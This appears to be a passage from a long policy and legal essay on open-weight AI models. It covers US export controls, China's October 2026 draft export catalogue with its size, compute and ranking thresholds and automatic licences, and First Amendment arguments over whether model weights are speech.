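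Z.ai's case shows that a listing does little to restrict open weights. BIS listed the company in January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu. Z.ai later published GLM 5.2, which Hugging Face, an American company, ran to investigate the July 2026 break-in. BIS also listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, as Space Daily's *US imposes trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China* reports. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* argues that open release has worked for China under this kind of pressure, partly because the models can be distributed abroad without an export licence.

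A listing could still deter cautious customers, and some websites might close a listed company's account to be safe. But American businesses already depend on these models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), a column on a November report by two House committees. Listing Moonshot now would not take those weights back from Anysphere. Treasury sanctions could go further and forbid payments to Moonshot, though the Berman Amendment might still protect a free download.

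### Where export controls can still work

Khawam thinks export controls can still work at chokepoints such as the supply of computing power and the services that help users customise models, according to Lawfare's summary of his article, reprinted in Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*. He thinks controls on the weights face legal and practical obstacles, and he expects open models to remain widely available whatever the United States does. He therefore wants the government to work out what its existing tools can do before another crisis forces it to improvise.

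Computing power is a promising target because developers need a lot of it before they have any weights to publish. Early evidence supports this view. Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people who spoke to Reuters for The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them thought Kimi K4 could be delayed until about mid-2027. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was already late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, and the chip rule could delay it further.

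These forecasts came from anonymous sources when the rule was a week old, and developers may find ways around it. Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says it matches models three or four times its size. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese chips can support long training runs.

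Computing power also limits who can run a published model, but how much depends on the model's size. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. A foreign ministry that wanted to serve thousands of staff would need many more chips. A model with seven billion weights runs on a good laptop, so chip controls cannot stop anyone from using it.

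Controls on customisation would be narrower. If an American company fine-tunes a public model for a foreign police force and delivers the new weights, those weights are unpublished and BIS can require a licence for them. Khawam's approach could therefore deny some users expert help, but users with enough skill and hardware could still download the original model and fine-tune it themselves.

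## China's October 2026 draft controls on exporting large models

In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring a licence to export the country's largest AI models. Like the American rules, the draft exempts technology that is already public. But a Chinese company would need a licence to post a covered model's weights for the first time, which the government says it would issue automatically. The licence requirement is still a proposal, but a duty to register exports in advance has applied since 16 October.

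### The catalogue before October 2026

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) have revised China's catalogue of controlled technologies several times since 2001. The catalogue bans the export of technologies in its prohibited part and requires a licence to export those in its restricted part. Other technologies can be exported freely, but the exporter must register the contract, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

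The catalogue has tended to list things China makes better than its competitors. According to ChinaTalk (2026), recent additions have mostly been methods for processing rare earths and making magnets and battery materials. The previous revision, MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), added several technologies for manufacturing lithium-ion batteries.

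The ministries added AI to the catalogue in August 2020, restricting interactive AI interfaces and systems that recommend content by analysing users' data. The Trump administration had just threatened to ban TikTok unless its American assets were sold, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Both AI entries are still in force. China's separate Export Control Law covers dual-use, military and nuclear items, including technical data about them. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* warns manufacturers that a model is not free of control merely because it is open source. Excluding a model from the catalogue would not by itself exempt it from the Export Control Law.

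MOFCOM first considered a much harsher rule. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights while still letting them use the models through the cloud. Some companies told officials that the stricter proposals could slow Chinese AI development, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國也打算緊縮AI與晶片技術出口管制 限制海外下載「模型權重」*, a Taiwanese summary of the report. A Reuters account in 世界新聞網's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流* added that the limits might apply only to future models. The October draft still allows downloads, so the companies may have partly persuaded MOFCOM.

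### Announcement 48 and the duty to register

On 16 October the two ministries published Announcement 48 of 2026, which proposes 40 additions to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Jincheng Tongda & Neal count 6 bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries.

Among other things, the proposed AI bans cover systems that are very good at writing and running malicious code, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. The licence requirements cover large models, advanced agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), chip designs, technology for computing clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips, and translation systems for languages spoken in China. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, goes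 through the whole list in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*.

The registration duty did not wait for the consultation. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, an exporter must register on a MOFCOM website before exporting any of the 40 technologies, even if the export had already begun by 16 October and was not yet complete. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) gives the four situations in which this applies:

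- transferring ownership of a technology abroad;
- licensing Chinese technology for use abroad;
- a change that puts the technology's owner or controller in foreign hands; and
- anything else that MOFCOM specifies by notice.

The third situation resembles the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. The new duty would require the parties to a similar deal to register it even if no file crossed a border.

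Posting weights most likely counts as licensing, because a permissive licence such as MIT authorises people everywhere to use the model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example. The registration form also has a field for exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. A developer about to publish a covered model would therefore be wise to register, though the form also asks for the recipient and destination, which someone posting a file for anonymous download does not know.

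Registration gives the government information and some warning, but it is not an application for permission. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution against treating the draft's bans and licence requirements as if they already applied.

### Which large models the draft covers

The entry on large models covers their "core technology", which includes the weights and key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The entry also covers the underlying source code, the architecture design, and methods for improving training or making the finished model run faster. A company could therefore need a licence to explain an unpublished training method to a foreign partner, even if it kept the weights in China.

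A model comes under the entry if it meets any one of three thresholds:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, which for this purpose means weights; or
- its capability is at a "global leading" level.

The first figure is the same one the United States used in ECCN 4E091. Chinese officials had access to the American rule in Chinese, since a MOFCOM website hosts 赛迪智库's *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a translation that the think tank said it hoped would help the relevant Chinese authorities. For now the threshold would cover almost no models. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

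The parameter threshold matters more, because Chinese developers are short of computing power and often use mixture-of-experts models. These models have a very large number of parameters but use only a small part of them for each piece of text, so training them takes much less computation than their size suggests. Since mid-2024 four Chinese models have reached two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, and in September Alibaba announced plans for models of five to ten trillion. A developer could avoid this threshold by limiting a model to 1.9 trillion parameters.

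It would then have to avoid the third threshold, which is harder. A note to the entry defines "global leading" as ranking in the world's top ten in public evaluations by mainstream Chinese or foreign testers or by large industry platforms. The ranking can measure overall performance, a specialised ability, number of calls from users, safety, training efficiency or something else. ChinaTalk points out that the note names no ranking body and that a top-ten place on a single narrow measure might be enough. A cheap and popular model could therefore be controlled even if it isn't especially capable.

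The timing of this test is also odd, because nobody can publicly rank a model until outsiders have tried it. If a developer posts the weights on launch day, the model has no ranking when it leaves China and is already public by the time it gets one. If the developer offers the model as a hosted service first, testers may rank it in the top ten before the weights are released. Read literally, the test would therefore penalise staged releases, which give everyone more time to find problems. MOFCOM could avoid this by counting the developer's own test results, but the note refers to public evaluations.

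### Whether "important data" is a separate test

Press reports disagree about how these thresholds relate to the training data. The Straits Times describes a control on models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank in the top ten. Chinese regulators define important data, broadly, as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. If the report is right, a company could keep a huge model outside the control by not training it on such data.

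The closer readings of the draft annex contradict this. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat meeting any one of the large-model thresholds as sufficient, and place training on important data under another entry. ChinaTalk and Colville also write that one threshold is enough. Shivam, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, also treats training on important data and the technical thresholds as separate grounds.

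The detail of the data entry makes their reading convincing. It has exclusions of its own, one for important data that is lawfully available to the public and another for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data. To use the second, the developer must also show that:

- the data did not substantially improve the model's ability to develop core technologies in the field concerned;
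- it took the necessary security measures; and
- the model does not reproduce the data in its answers.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal add that meeting these conditions does not exempt a model from the entry on core technology, which suggests that the conditions and the entry are separate tests.

A two-trillion-parameter model therefore needs a licence even if its developer trained it entirely on public web pages. A small model far below all three thresholds may also need one if it was trained on a power company's confidential network data, even if the developer does not export the data.

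### Three provisions on openness

In a question-and-answer statement reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), MOFCOM said that technology that has "already" entered the public domain, through open-sourcing, academic papers or other means, would be outside export control. The announcement contains the same exclusion, according to IT之家's *商务部、科技部拟修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》，增列部分人工智能、生物医药、光伏技术* (2026). As in the Wassenaar notes, "public domain" seems to refer to free availability, not copyright. MOFCOM did not explain in its statement whether a model counts as public if its licence restricts redistribution or commercial use, which is already a problem under American law.

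Another provision excludes hosted access from the controls. A Chinese company may let foreigners use a covered model through an API, app, website or subscription service without a licence, because the restricted technology stays in China. This is nearly the reverse of the US Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic.

The same provision excludes "lightweight" deployment on local devices, even though the weights leave China. Colville suggests the term may refer to compressed models on laptops. MOFCOM has not said how much a developer must shrink a model for it to count as lightweight, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies not to rely on the label.

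Finally, MOFCOM promises automatic licences for some exports that remain controlled, including open-sourcing AI technology, running a model in the company's own data centre abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards.

### Does a first open release need a licence?

Openly releasing a large model's weights would require an export licence if the ministries adopt the draft in its present form. MOFCOM's statement lists open-sourcing among the kinds of technology export that qualify for an automatic licence. If uploading the weights made them public and thereby exempted them from the controls, there would be nothing to license. The exclusion for public technology therefore has to mean technology that was public before the export. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* also concludes that open-weight models would still legally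 need a licence.

The Dutch district court reached much the same result in Ron Fouchier's bird flu case by interpreting an exemption narrowly. The Chinese draft does so more openly and gives the first publisher an easy way to comply, which Fouchier did not have.

A developer might try to get around the requirement by first publishing the model on a website that only people in China can use, then claiming that it is already public when releasing it abroad. MOFCOM's statement does not require the earlier publication to have been international. But officials who had created a special licence for open-sourcing would be very unlikely to accept a workaround that made the licence unnecessary, and MOFCOM could rule it out in the final text.

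Automatic licences are only for restricted technology. No licence is available for technology in the prohibited part of the catalogue, so a company that had trained a model on core data could not publish it at all. A general-purpose model that turned out to be very good at writing malicious code might also be prohibited, depending on the wording of the catalogue entry. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think a system's category may depend partly on whether it is mainly intended for sensitive targets, and a general-purpose model is not mainly intended for them.

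### How automatic approval might work

MOFCOM says the procedure will "basically" achieve 即报即出, which means roughly that the exporter reports and then exports at once.

China does not yet have an automatic licensing procedure for technology. Colville notes that the country's Foreign Trade Law provides for automatic licences for goods when the government wants to monitor trade in them. China has used these for imports since 2004, and they usually take ten working days. A wait that long would be a noticeable delay for an AI company. Moonshot planned to post Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the hosted service. With that wait, a licence requested on launch day would have arrived three days after the planned release.

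Goods also have to pass through customs, where an official can ask for the licence. Nobody checks an upload, so the government would have to rely on developers to apply for a licence, and it would have to punish those who did not.

MOFCOM has not said whether officials may refuse an automatic licence, on what grounds they could do so, or whether they may ask for safety tests before issuing one. It is also unclear whether one licence would cover later versions of a model. Developers often post a corrected file a few days after a release, and waiting another ten days for each correction would be impractical.

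If officials cannot refuse a licence, the requirement only notifies the government of a release, much like the email that the United States still requires for some encryption code. If they can refuse, it is an ordinary licensing requirement with a promise of fast processing. Colville expects open-sourcing to continue much as before and thinks monitoring is the priority, but he adds that the ministries could later use the procedure to delay or block a release. There is some precedent for this in the export licensing that China announced for certain rare earths in April 2025. Colville writes that MOFCOM's slow processing of applications crippled supplies abroad.

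### Kimi K3 and a larger successor

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it is above the size threshold whatever its training data. But Moonshot published the weights before the draft appeared, so they would fall under the exclusion for public technology. The company would not need a licence to leave the file on Hugging Face or to email a copy to a bank in Jakarta.

The exclusion covers only what Moonshot has made public. The company would need a licence to share its private training code with the bank, or to give the bank an unpublished version of K3 that it had fine-tuned for the bank. An American company that fine-tunes K3 in California would need nothing from MOFCOM, because no technology leaves China.

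Now suppose that a Chinese developer trains a new model with three trillion parameters using 3 × 10^25 operations. The numbers are realistic. A common estimate puts training computation at six times the number of weights in use, multiplied by the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 100 billion of its three trillion weights at a time and trains on 50 trillion tokens needs

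6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations.

This is less than a third of the computing threshold, but the model exceeds the parameter threshold by 50%. Exceeding either threshold is enough, so the developer needs a licence to post the weights. Under the reading in The Straits Times, it would need one only if the training data included important data.

The table shows how the draft would treat the two models if the ministries adopted it unchanged and the new model fell under no other entry.

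| What the Chinese developer does | Kimi K3 | New three-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Serves foreign customers from computers in China | No licence | No licence |
| Posts the weights for anyone to download | No licence, because they are already public | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | No licence for the public weights | Automatic licence |
| Sends the weights privately to a foreign bank | No licence for the public weights | Ordinary licence |
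| Gives a foreign partner unpublished training code | Ordinary licence, or an automatic one for qualifying joint research | The same |

For the new model, the draft has the same oddity that ECCN 4E091 had. MOFCOM might refuse to let the developer send the weights to one bank, yet automatically approve their release to the public. Unlike ECCN 4E091, the draft would give the regulator advance notice of the open release and might let it stop the release.

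If the developer publishes the model before the new catalogue takes effect, it needs no licence under the draft, though it should probably register. Once published, the model is in the same position as Kimi K3.

### Safety, know-how or bargaining power

MOFCOM says the controls are for safety. It says terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against power networks, defence companies and government systems, and that AI must remain under human control. The concern is probably genuine. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials were worried about the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws, and the draft would require a licence to export some AI technology that finds such flaws.

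This explanation fits the entry on large models much less well. Size, training compute and popularity are poor indicators of the harm a model could do. The Indian Express also points to the other entries. Chip designs and methods for running chips from different makers in one cluster carry no obvious risk of misuse, and the announcement also covers solar panels.

Those entries make more sense as a way to protect valuable know-how. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, describes the draft as a decision to guard technologies in which China now leads. It notes that Chinese solar companies sometimes helped create their own competitors by exporting production lines. ChinaTalk cites a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping tied the protection of intellectual property to national security. This account fits less well with the draft's promise to approve open releases, since a company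 that publishes its weights gives away much of its know-how. But most open releases leave out the training data and training code, which the draft would protect.

Commentators who stress bargaining power can more easily explain the automatic licence. The Indian Express calls the draft a switch, because it changes little today but would let Beijing slow or stop the flow of technology later. HK01 sees it as a counterpart to American controls on chips. MOFCOM calls the revision routine and denies that it is aimed at any country, but Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, thinks it is more than routine maintenance. MOFCOM has also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for sharing technology and building up their AI capabilities, so it evidently sees access to Chinese technology as something it can offer friendly countries.

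The ministries may have chosen the automatic licence as a compromise between officials who wanted to limit downloads and companies whose business abroad depends on those downloads, without planning to use it as a weapon. It would give the government the same power whatever their intent.

### The consultation and the incentive to publish early

The consultation closed on 15 November 2026. By early December the ministries did not appear to have published a final catalogue or a response to the comments, so the thresholds and exclusions could still change.

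ChinaTalk expects companies to consider bringing forward releases that would exceed the thresholds, because the exclusion for public technology means that anything they publish before the rule takes effect stays outside it. On 20 October, four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system that makes AI models run more efficiently. Colville argues that DeepInfer might have needed a licence under the draft because it is a method for running a leading model faster. That model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was then the most used on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models.

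DeepInfer is weak evidence of a rush to publish, because DeepSeek may have planned the release months earlier. If developers trust the promise of automatic approval and expect to wait a few days at most, they have little reason to publish an unfinished model just to avoid the form. A company that expects officials to start refusing licences during the next trade dispute would have more reason to publish early.

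## Whether free-speech law protects the publication of weights

If the United States required a licence for a first open release, as the Chinese draft would, an American developer could challenge the requirement under the First Amendment. By early December 2026 no court appeared to have ruled on whether model weights are speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls the question unclear. The developer would have to persuade a judge that weights are speech and that the government's reasons for restricting them are inadequate. The second would probably be harder, since in 2001 an appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it.

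### The argument that weights are not speech

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment does not normally cover weights because their main use is to make a machine act. The courts in *Bernstein* and *Junger* treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. Rozenshtein prints a toy model's source code next to its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert would learn nothing from reading the weights.

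Rozenshtein calls weights instructions, which is not quite right. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, points out that weights are data, and that a separate program holds the instructions and does the arithmetic. This matters somewhat, because American courts have reviewed restrictions on instructions, such as those for making illegal drugs, fairly leniently. But it does little to weaken Rozenshtein's main point, because people also copy data for practical use, as when they copy the pattern cut into a key to open a door.

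Rozenshtein also uses an example from the law professor Orin Kerr's criticism of *Junger*. The best way for a padlock's designer to explain how it works is to hand it over and let the other person take it apart. The padlock then conveys information about itself, but so does every other object, and if that were enough for protection, the First Amendment would apply to everything. A developer could answer that Kerr's argument would also exclude source code, which the Sixth Circuit protects. That answer works within the Sixth Circuit, but the Third Circuit has adopted Kerr's reasoning.

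*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) adds that an automated process, not a human, produces weights. It cites a Supreme Court test under which conduct is expressive if someone means to convey "a particularized message" and viewers would probably understand it, and argues that a weights file meets neither condition.

Each of these points has a good reply. In a 1995 case about a parade, the Supreme Court said that expression needs no precise message, because otherwise the Constitution would not protect Jackson Pollock's paintings or Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse. A newspaper is clearly speaking when it prints a frame from a security camera, even though a machine produced the image automatically. And in the DVD case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit said that it does not matter how easily people can understand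 a work. It reasoned that a novel encoded in ones and zeros would still be a novel.

Decoding a digital copy of a novel recovers what the novelist wrote, but a weights file has no original text to recover. I therefore think it matters less whether people can read the file than whether anyone uses it to tell someone something.

### Whether interpretability research makes weights readable

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model. Salib and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that leading experts had needed months and a lot of computing power just to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. The methods have since improved. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a newer technique, which traces a model's steps from prompt to answer, gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

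But even much better analysis tools would not turn the file into a message. Although a biologist can learn a lot from a bacterial culture with a microscope, that does not make the culture a form of communication. Rozenshtein's argument does not depend on the tools remaining poor, because he had already allowed for "sophisticated computational analysis" when he called weights unreadable.

Interpretability research helps the developer more as evidence of how scientists use weights, like the cryptographers' statements in *Bernstein*. A researcher who claims to have found, say, the part of a model that recognises irony could tell a judge that she posts the weights because colleagues cannot check the claim without them. She could then base an argument on the Third Circuit's factors from the New Jersey gun-file case.

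The same evidence would be less helpful to a company that posts a large model for customers to build on, so protection might vary from one release to another. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) similarly expects protection for code in general to depend on how expressive judges find it. The Supreme Court could change this. In its pending petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", or only code with further signs of expressiveness. Even a win for Defense Distributed would leave room to argue that weights are not communicative code.

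### The argument that language models are made of speech

Paradis makes the most ambitious case for protection. He argues that a language model's training data consists of speech and that the people who select the data exercise editorial judgement, so the model should get no less protection than its parts. He also argues that the weights carry a point of view, because a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that presenting a "curated compilation" of other people's speech is expressive, even when algorithms do the curating.

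Paradis answers the objection that weights are only numbers by comparing them to a compact disc, which holds music as tiny marks that nobody can read without a player, and to a digital image, which is unintelligible until software decodes it. But a player reproduces the song that the band recorded, while a language model produces sentences that nobody composed, including ones that contradict each other. Salib and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that its user and everyone at OpenAI might reject. Paradis accepts that a model abstracts its data far more than ordinary compression does, but replies that no existing doctrine makes this difference legally relevant. His reading of the cases is fair, but none of them involved anything like a language model.

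*Moody* also gives the argument less support than it appears to. A social media user sees the posts that the company chose, but someone who downloads weights doesn't see the training data. Reasoning from the parts to the whole would also imply that a spam filter's weights are pure speech, because engineers train the filter on a large collection of emails and make many choices about which ones to include. Few people would accept that conclusion.

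The free-speech argument is much stronger against a law aimed at opinions. Paradis describes how Chinese regulators review training data and answers to make sure that models express approved ideas. If Congress banned open models that criticised the President, Salib and his colleagues would agree that the ban was unconstitutional. A capability threshold is different because it applies to what a model can do, such as break into a power station, regardless of the model's politics.

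Paradis limits his argument to language models and assumes that a model trained on protein structures gets only the protection given to scientific data. On his view, a tool for designing proteins would have a weaker claim to protection than a chatbot, although some biologists might consider it more dangerous.

### Weights as data and the right to run a model

The best precedent for protecting data as speech is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted the sale of pharmacy records that showed which drugs each doctor prescribed, and drug companies wanted the records for marketing. The Supreme Court struck the law down and said that creating and spreading information is speech. A developer could argue that weights are also information because they are a compressed statistical summary of their training text.

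Rozenshtein considers this argument and compares weights to a seismograph's raw output, which is also meaningless to look at. He replies that people mostly use weights to run a model, and only rarely as a description of something in the world. This seems right for most downloads. Someone who runs a chatbot on a laptop learns nothing from the weights themselves, unlike the drug companies in *Sorrell*, which learned facts from the records.

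One free-speech argument concerns the people who use a model to write, translate and ask questions. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that what AI models produce is speech, not conduct. If people have a right to receive that speech, a ban on the weights that produce it may violate that right. Rozenshtein accepts this in principle, because the government could not ban a video game just by calling its object code a machine instruction. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, likewise argued in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) for the NTIA's study of open weights that the First Amendment limits restrictions on using open models as well as on publishing them.

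Rozenshtein replies that most people use closed models or reach a model through the cloud, so they don't need the weights. That is true of most users, but some do need them. A journalist with leaked documents may not want to send them to someone else's server, and Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate its July 2026 break-in. The June order to Anthropic also showed that hosted access can end in an evening. A court would probably ask what alternatives remain. If many good open models stayed legal, a ban on the few most dangerous ones would burden users much less than a ban on all open models.

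An American's right to receive foreign material could also matter. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American who wanted to download a Chinese model could cite the case against an import ban, but would first have to persuade the court that the model was expressive.

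### *Corley*: protected code and a valid ban

In November 1999 Eric Corley, the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, posted DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from films on DVD. Eight film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids distributing tools that get around copy protection. Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley not to post the program or knowingly link to it, and a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, upheld the order in November 2001.

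The judges agreed with Corley that DeCSS was speech, noting that experienced programmers can read even object code, whose status the *Bernstein* panel had left undecided. But they also compared the program to a skeleton key, since anyone could use it to open a locked film without understanding the code. The Act restricted DeCSS because of that function, regardless of what the code expressed, so the court applied intermediate scrutiny under *United States v. O'Brien*.

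FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, an essay from a free-speech group, recounts the case behind that test. David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a South Boston courthouse in 1966 to persuade others to oppose the war. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government had punished him for destroying the card and not for his message. *Corley* applied the same reasoning to a computer program, holding that the law could restrict the program's function even though this made it harder for programmers to share the ideas expressed in its code.

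### A release ban under the *O'Brien* test

Suppose Congress bans publishing the weights of any model that, in government tests, can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself or guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Publishing research papers and source code remains legal. A developer whose model falls under the ban sues.

The government should have little difficulty meeting the first of the four *O'Brien* conditions, that it has the power to make the rule, because Congress can regulate interstate and foreign commerce.

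The second requirement is an important government interest, and preventing mass deaths plainly qualifies. Salib and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has accepted much smaller interests, such as keeping broadcast television available. But the government also has to show that the harm is real and that the ban would reduce it. If foreign developers can publish equally good models within months, the ban would mostly just delay the harm. A delay may be enough, since Kaplan issued his order even though copies of DeCSS were already on many other sites, and a few months could give hospitals and banks time to repair their software.

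I think the government's case is weakest on the third condition, that its interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression. A model that breaks into computers does harm directly, as DeCSS did, but one that explains how to grow a virus does harm only if somebody learns from the explanation. A rule against that explanation looks like a rule about content.

The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach two organisations on the government's terrorism list how to resolve disputes peacefully, but a statute banned training them. The Court declined to use the *O'Brien* test because the statute applied to the group because of what it planned to say. It reviewed the ban more strictly but still upheld it, six to three.

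Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, sees *Holder* as favorable to regulators because the government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. He thinks the precedent applies better to models that help people make biological weapons than to more abstract fears about losing control of AI. But the Court stressed that the statute covered only help coordinated with the listed groups, not independent speech. A developer who posts weights publicly is not coordinating with anyone, so *Holder* supports a release ban less firmly than Mark suggests.

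The fourth condition is that the rule restricts no more speech than it needs to. It does not have to be the least restrictive rule possible, but it must reasonably fit its purpose. A threshold based on test results is more likely to meet this condition than one based only on training compute, which would also cover a large model that writes well but has little ability in chemistry. Exempting papers and source code would also help.

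Salib and his colleagues applied this reasoning to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that a model lacked certain extremely hazardous capabilities or to take precautions that an open release would probably make impossible. Salib and his colleagues thought the bill was constitutional, but that it would not be if officials rejected every certification without reading it. They compared it to a ban on outdoor fires during a dry summer, which is valid even though it temporarily prevents protesters from burning effigies.

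The table shows how the level of review would affect this hypothetical ban.

| How a court sees the restriction | Test | What the government must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights are not speech | Rational basis | A reasonable link to a legitimate purpose | The ban stands |
| Weights are speech, but the ban targets their function | Intermediate scrutiny | An important interest, evidence of real harm and a reasonable fit | The ban probably stands |
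| The ban targets what the model communicates | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule | Uncertain, and dependent on the evidence |

Paradis wants strict scrutiny, the last row, to apply to every law that targets the size, development or distribution of language models, though he accepts that national-security laws sometimes survive it. I think courts will most likely apply the test in the middle row, because they have repeatedly upheld restrictions on software based on what it does. But a judge could easily choose strict scrutiny for the virus-making part of the ban, and Congress would be wise to gather evidence that could meet that standard.

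Recent AI cases suggest that judges are reluctant to suspend laws of this kind. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images of people, finding that the balance of harms weighed heavily in the state's favour (Kim, 2026, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). The Minnesota law concerned a product's function rather than its weights, but a judge could assess a ban on releasing weights in much the same way.

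### When a licence is a prior restraint

A prior restraint stops publication before it happens, whereas a ban enforced by later penalties lets the publisher take the risk and argue in court afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are invalid. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed one only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. The judge in the *Progressive* case thought the government had met that standard. To stop a release of weights by court order, the government would need similarly strong evidence about that model.

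Licensing systems have their own rules, which come from *Freedman v. Maryland*. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland prosecuted him, though it admitted that the board would have approved the film. In 1965 the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the system put the burden on the exhibitor and lacked a short deadline and prompt review by a judge, the other safeguards that the *Bernstein* panel later looked for.

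In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a group that wanted to hold rallies for legalising marijuana challenged the city's permit rules for large park events. The Court held that the *Freedman* procedures did not apply, because officials judged applications on crowding and damage to the grass, not on what anyone would say. The city still needed clear standards and a way for applicants to challenge decisions in court.

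A licence for weights looks more like a park permit if officials test only whether a model can break into computers, and more like film censorship if they read its answers about viruses and refuse permission because of what the answers say. Even under the more lenient rule for park permits, the government would lose if, for example, the statute let officials refuse a licence whenever release "might" harm national security.

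In a second DVD case, an industry group sued people in California who had posted DeCSS, arguing that it revealed a trade secret. In 2004 a state appeals court threw out the order against one of them, Andrew Bunner, as an unlawful prior restraint, because hundreds of websites had carried the program before the suit began and there was probably no secret left to protect. The result differs from *Corley* because copyright law bans the tool whether or not it is secret. An export control meant to keep weights from foreign governments depends on secrecy, so it would be hard to justify once the weights were widely available.

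### Building the safeguards into a licence

Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. One practical reason is that a legislature cannot know how the courts will classify weights, and if it guesses wrong, a court could strike down the whole system after developers have spent years complying with it. The protections also guard against officials who delay a release because they dislike the developer.

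Mark would require the government to set clear standards, decide promptly, bear the burden of justifying refusals and allow access to a judge. He suggests that AI companies' own safety frameworks could serve as incomplete templates for defining the risks. He also argues that due process, the separate constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, requires the government to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Mark wrote the paper under the supervision of Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which presents it as a starting point for further work.

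A statute that followed these ideas might work like this:

1. The law names the dangerous capabilities, and an agency publishes the tests and passing scores in advance.
2. A developer whose model is above an initial threshold gives the agency the weights and the planned release date.
3. The agency has 30 days. If it does nothing, the developer may publish.
4. If the agency wants to stop the release, it must sue within those 30 days and show the judge why the model fails.
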